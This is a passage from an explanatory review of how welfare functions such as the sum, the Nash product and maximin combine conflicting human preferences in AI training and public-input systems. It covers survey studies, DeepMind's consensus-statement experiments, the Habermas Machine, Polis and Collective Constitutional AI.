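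Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the purchased labels and the guesses. With 20% of the true labels, the policy achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement it would have gained from all of them. The choice of welfare function made little difference by this stage. In the two collections where they compared four settings, each measure of utility varied by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. Finding the labels that the guessing model got wrong seems to have mattered more than deciding whose errors to fix first.

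In a small test, 13 people ranked responses by how well they suited the written profiles, not by their own preferences. The method's average rank was 2.30, against 2.75 for random selection and 2.31 for a policy trained on all the true labels, which ranked first more often than the method did. As in the GlobalOpinionQA experiment, the model was told whom it was answering, so the trade-off between profiles was over which ones got accurate labels, not over a common answer.

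### Comparing the sum and the product directly

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how adding and multiplying rewards behave in training, although it didn't combine different people's preferences. It trained models on several objectives at once, such as giving a correct answer and using the required format. One baseline added the rewards for each response, and another multiplied them, which resembles a response-level Nash product. Both used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm unrelated to Ramesh and colleagues' method of the same abbreviation.

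| Test | Model | Rewards added | Rewards multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, overall score | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| Science questions, overall score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Science questions, overall score | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 67.6 |
| Calling software tools, correct format | Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| Calling software tools, benchmark's own accuracy score | Qwen2.5-3B | 51.3 | 51.0 |
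| Helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, average score | Qwen2.5-3B | 5.57 | 5.57 |

Neither adding nor multiplying rewards is consistently better. On the harder of the two science tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B used the required format 77% of the time after training with addition but 38% with multiplication, almost the same as before training. This may be because multiplying by a reward near zero hides progress on the others, but DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned the format better with multiplication on the same test. Liang and colleagues' own method, like Xiong and Singh's, trains a policy for each reward and then combines the policies. It had the best overall score on the science questions with all three models.

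*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) compares the utilitarian and Nash rules using simulated users with different preferences, but no language model. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, observes which one a user prefers, and tries to learn what to choose. With randomly generated preferences, the utilitarian algorithms had the highest total welfare and those designed for the Nash product had the highest Nash product, as one would expect. The Nash algorithms also left the worst-off user better off and produced less inequality. On both measures, they came close to a baseline that treats users evenly but is inefficient.

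This agrees with the running example, but random preferences can't show how large the differences would be among real annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some connections between social choice and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

None of these studies trains the same language model under the weighted sum, the Nash product and maximin on one set of human labels. Such an experiment would need prompts on which people really disagree, a single model that gets no information about who is asking, and new members of each group to judge the answers. Researchers would also have to report results for several weights and zero points, since these can change the outcome as much as the rule does. The Community Alignment dataset already records which annotator gave each label. But Wojtowicz and colleagues' sample of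 it averages only 57 comparisons per person, so researchers would probably have to fit rewards to groups of annotators instead of individuals.

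## Which rule do people prefer, and which have public-input systems used?

To compare the weighted sum with the Nash product, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, showed people possible outcomes and asked which one they would choose. Most participants chose the outcome favored by the Nash product. Researchers who build systems for collecting public opinion have tried an average, a ranked vote and a product.

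### Three groups and three proposals

Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals, which would affect three groups of 33 people differently. Depending on the scenario, the proposals shortened waits or journeys, made visits cheaper or lengthened lives. The participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

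| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Moore and colleagues ran four versions of the survey, with 102 participants in each. The first gave only the numbers. The second added a bar chart in which the sum's choice covers the largest area, the third added a three-dimensional chart in which the Nash product's choice has the largest volume, and the fourth added both charts. The table covers scenarios where every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. For each version, it shows the 216 choices in which the two rules disagreed and the 132 in which they agreed.

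| Version | Rules disagree: chose the Nash product's proposal | Rules disagree: chose the sum's proposal | Rules disagree: chose neither | Rules agree: chose their shared proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) | 56 (42%) |
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) | 97 (73%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) | 85 (64%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) | 100 (76%) |

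In every version, people chose the Nash product's proposal more often than the one third expected from guessing, and the sum's proposal less often. The Nash product did best with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, so the charts probably helped people understand the numbers instead of steering them. Without a chart, the answers were noisy. More people chose the proposal that neither rule favoured than the sum's, and fewer than half chose the best proposal when the rules agreed. People also preferred the Nash product in a second set of scenarios, with outcomes drawn at random between 1 and 101.

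### Is it the Nash product that people like?

In the example, proposal three is also the most equal, and maximin selects it too. In the main scenarios, where groups are the same size and every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, the Nash product ranks all possible proposals in the same order as leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin. A proposal that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651, while one that leaves any group with 1 has a product of at most 10,201. The counts in the table therefore support leximin as much as the Nash product.

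Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with maximin. They report that people strongly preferred the Nash product, but they show this result in a chart without the counts. In the main scenarios, maximin either picks the same option as the Nash product or leaves a tie, so the random scenarios are the better test of which rule people prefer.

They then tried a sum with a penalty for inequality, which scores a proposal by

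(1 − α) × average outcome − α × average gap between groups.

Here α is the strength of the penalty, not the exponent of the power means. With α = 0.3, proposal three in the example scores about 36 and proposal two about 27. Moore and colleagues tested eleven values of α from 0 to 1. Whenever this rule and the Nash product chose different proposals, more participants agreed with the Nash product. But with α at 0.2 or 0.3, the two rules chose the same proposal in all 28 scenarios, so the participants' answers fit a mildly inequality-averse sum as well as they fit the Nash product. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing cases where the two rules are harder to tell apart.

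Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and his coauthors, in which participants preferred maximising total utility to maximising the utility of the worst-off person. These findings are still compatible with a preference for the Nash product, which lies between the sum and maximin in the family of power means, because someone could prefer the sum to maximin and the Nash product to both. Moore and colleagues found only one earlier study that compared the sum and the Nash product directly. In that study, Binmore and coauthors reported that it was harder to push people towards the sum's answer.

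The wording of the question may also matter. Asking people for the "best compromise" encourages them to favor an even split, while people asked for the best policy might accept a less even split for a larger total. Participants were also judging outcomes for other people and had no stake in them.

### What the survey left out

All the participants lived in the United States and worked on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. To take part, they had to answer all 13 questions about reading charts correctly, and 646 of 3,239 people did. This screening made the answers more reliable but the sample less like the general public.

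The groups were always equal in size, so the survey can't show how people would weigh a majority of 70 against a minority of 30. In the running example, the three rules give different results only when groups are weighted by headcount. The participants also couldn't choose a mixture of proposals, although the Nash product and maximin often give different results when mixtures are allowed.

Finally, the survey's participants saw each group's benefit in dollars, minutes, days or years, counted from zero, whereas annotators' labels have no unit or zero point. If we add 100 to every number in the example, the product is 4.1 million for proposal two and 3.4 million for proposal three, so the Nash product switches to proposal two, the sum's choice. Participants may have had a view about how to share a benefit fairly without having one about where its zero point should be.

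Moore and colleagues gave the same task to several language models. Without a description of either calculation, GPT-4 chose the proposal favored by the Nash product in 63 of the 72 responses where the two rules favored different proposals, and never chose the one favored by the sum. But when both rules favored the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 of 40 responses, about the same rate as people who saw only numbers. This is a reason to be careful about asking a model to find a fair compromise, even if it seems to share people's preference for the Nash product.

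### How often do the rules disagree?

Moore and colleagues estimated how often the sum and the Nash product select different options, in their own scenarios and in three existing datasets.

| Data | Cases in which the rules disagree | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenarios, with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101 | 162 of 19,657 | 0.8% |
| Random scenarios, with outcomes from 1 to 101 | 172,144 of 999,901 | 17% |
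| Value Kaleidoscope: values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas | 1,521 of 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality: demographic groups' ratings of behaviour | 3 of 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine: countries' preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare | 89 of 12,600 | 0.7% |

Moore and colleagues report that the rules disagreed in 15% of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, but their own counts give 1.5%. If the counts are right, the rules disagreed in fewer than one in 50 cases in all three existing datasets. They call the estimates ballpark figures because they had to turn each dataset into utilities and group weights, and the results depend heavily on how they did so.

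A low average can hide prompts on which the rules often disagree. Most chatbot prompts have little to do with conflicting values, and any reasonable rule gives the same answer for these. The choice of rule matters for the rest, and Moore and colleagues point out that even a small percentage can add up to many decisions in a widely used system.

### Choosing a statement that a group can accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, put welfare functions into a working system. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. The system then looked for a statement that the whole group could accept:

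1. A language model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 candidate statements, based on the question and the group's opinions.
2. A reward model estimated how much each person would agree with each candidate, given what that person had written.
3. A welfare function combined these estimates into one score per candidate.
4. The system returned the candidate with the highest score.

The researchers used the welfare function only to choose among finished statements, so they could swap functions without retraining the language model. This is response-level aggregation, which suits the task better than it suits a chatbot because the group needs a single statement.

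The main version used the average of the estimates as its welfare function. Groups preferred its statements to those of the same base model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. In 65% of cases, a participant rated the system's best statement above the best opinion written by someone else in the group, though nobody had written those opinions to please the others. When a question divided the group, every member at least mildly agreed with the same statement 41% of the time.

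Bakker and colleagues also checked that the statements depended on who was in the group. When they secretly left some people's opinions out of the language model's input, those people agreed with the statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality nearly the same.

### Why did changing the welfare function make no difference?

In another experiment, Bakker and colleagues selected statements using the average, the Nash product and the minimum, then calculated all three welfare measures from the ratings people actually gave. None of the three rules did best on the measure it was meant to maximise. The only difference that was clearly more than chance was that statements chosen by the average had a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum.

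Bakker and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the average already raised the ratings of the people who agreed least, which left little for the other rules to improve. About half of the questions didn't divide the group. The candidates were probably also similar, because they all came from one model fine-tuned on well-rated consensus statements. The rules would disagree only if at least one candidate pleased most people but alienated somebody, and another was acceptable to everyone.

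The selection step had a limited effect. On topics like those in the training data, fine-tuning the language model improved agreement by 0.40 on the scale of the researchers' regression, and selecting the best of 16 candidates instead of a random one added only 0.12. On new topics, the figures were 0.35 and 0.26. Switching from one rule to another is likely to have a smaller effect than selection did.

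Errors in the reward model may explain why the minimum did worse than the average even on the measure it is meant to maximize. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, while errors in an average partly cancel out. Choosing by the minimum therefore tends to select the statement whose lowest estimate was reduced least by error.

The scale of the scores is another possible cause. Bakker and colleagues assumed "for simplicity" that scores were comparable between people, but they trained the reward model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated, so each person's scores could have a different zero point. Different zero points don't affect which candidate has the highest average, but they can change which one maximin or the Nash product selects.

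This experiment does not show that the three rules are interchangeable. A better test would start with candidates that people had already rated and on which the three rules were known to disagree.

### The Habermas Machine holds an election

Several of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine, which uses voting instead of a welfare function (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It also generates candidate statements and predicts what each group member will think of them, but it turns the predictions into rankings and holds a simulated election. The members then rank the winners of several such elections, and the same voting rule picks one. They criticize the chosen statement in writing, the system produces revised statements, and they vote again.

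*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) identifies the voting rule as the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by majority vote. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory.

Rankings need no common unit or zero point, so they avoid the problem with Bakker and colleagues' scores. The Schulze method also prevents identical statements from splitting the vote. Under Borda's rule, paraphrases can change the winner. But like other majority rules, the Schulze method ignores how strongly people feel, and it selects A in the running example.

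How well the Habermas Machine treats minorities therefore depends mostly on the statements it writes. Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people, and participants preferred its statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones 64% to 68% of the time, so the criticisms helped. A text analysis showed that the winning statements incorporated minority views. However, outside judges saw no significant difference between the machine and the mediators in whether their statements included the minority's view, and rated the machine better at capturing the majority's.

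Chooi and colleagues object that the finding about minority influence holds only on average, and that a voting rule should guarantee such influence in every group. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people consider the neutral statements equally good and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects the insult.

Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which appeared earlier as a way to choose between policies. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the statements the model would generate to it. In the running example, suppose the model writes A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%. The minority prefers 80% of these statements to A and can block it, and the majority can block B, so only C survives. If the model wrote all three equally often, the minority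 would prefer only 67% of the statements to A, too few to block it. The majority could still block B, and it could now block C as well, because it prefers A to C and A would make up 33% of the statements, above the 30% that a coalition with 70% of the voters must exceed. Only A would survive.

So this rule removes the need to choose a utility scale, but it requires choosing a model to generate the statements. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of statements has to be broadly acceptable to voters. In their simulations, ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable coalition would have strong grounds to veto. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually did well, but did worse when the researchers hadn't adapted them to the population.

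### Does Polis use a Nash product?

Polis is an open-source website for large public consultations, which the Taiwanese government has used on issues such as the regulation of Uber. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software finds points of consensus. It places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into between two and five opinion groups. It then gives each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

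score = P(agree in group 1) × … × P(agree in group G).

The score multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, as the Nash product multiplies gains. Each group's rate serves as its utility, with a zero point at no agreement, and every group has the same exponent, whatever its size. Small and colleagues say this helps to protect against the tyranny of the majority. No group has an absolute veto, because they estimate each rate as (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes). If all ten people who vote in a group reject a statement, that group contributes a factor of 1/12 instead of zero.

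Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used this score to train a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own published constitution. This meant a statement needed a score of at least 0.723.

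Even if one group agreed unanimously, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of the other to reach that threshold. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.69, so it fails, although about 88% of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is true in that most people in each group had to agree, but a simple majority of all participants wasn't enough.

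The score differs from a Nash bargain in several ways. It measures how many people agree with a statement, not how much they care about it. It gives no special protection to views that cut across the two groups, so a dissenting 20% of each group is outvoted. As with other rules that give groups equal weights, splitting a group can change the result. Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller support one statement, while 80% and 95% support another. The second scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.69. If the software split the larger group into two groups with identical views, the first would win by 0.67 to 0.61.

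The biggest difference is that group-aware consensus scores each statement separately. In a bargain over the whole constitution, one group could accept a principle it mildly dislikes in return for one it wants badly. Group-aware consensus would reject both principles, so the result contains what the groups already agreed on and leaves out any trades they might have made.

The product's protection also stops once the list of principles is complete. In the next stage, Constitutional AI, a language model compares responses using principles from the list, and a reward model is then trained on these comparisons. The principles therefore take the place of annotators, and training pools their conflicting judgments in much the same way as ordinary RLHF. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model and that in practice these trade-offs need "much more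 human input and care".

The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution. The two performed about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. The comparison doesn't show what the multiplication contributed. Measuring that would have required a third model, trained on the statements with the most support overall.

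That third constitution might not have been very different, because most statements weren't controversial. On the median statement, the shares of people agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points. The votes are public, so anyone could work out which principles the sum or maximin would have selected.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers have disclosed more about these experiments than about how they combine the judgments of paid annotators. *Collective Constitutional AI* gives the formula, the threshold and the data. OpenAI also funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI, according to Moats and Ganguly's *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025).

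For ordinary training, outsiders usually have to infer the rule from the method. InstructGPT, for example, used a single reward model, which implies something close to Borda's rule. Conitzer and colleagues call this way of combining diverse annotators' preferences "rather intransparent or flawed". They also quote the researchers who introduced Constitutional AI as saying they chose its original principles in a "fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

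These papers date from 2022 to 2024 and describe particular models, so they don't show how any developer combines preferences today. To make its rule clear, a developer would have to say how many people judged each pair, whether it took a majority vote before training, and how much weight each person or group received. If it used the Nash product, it would also have to give the zero point. If AI models supplied the comparisons, it would instead have to say who chose the principles and how often training applied each one.
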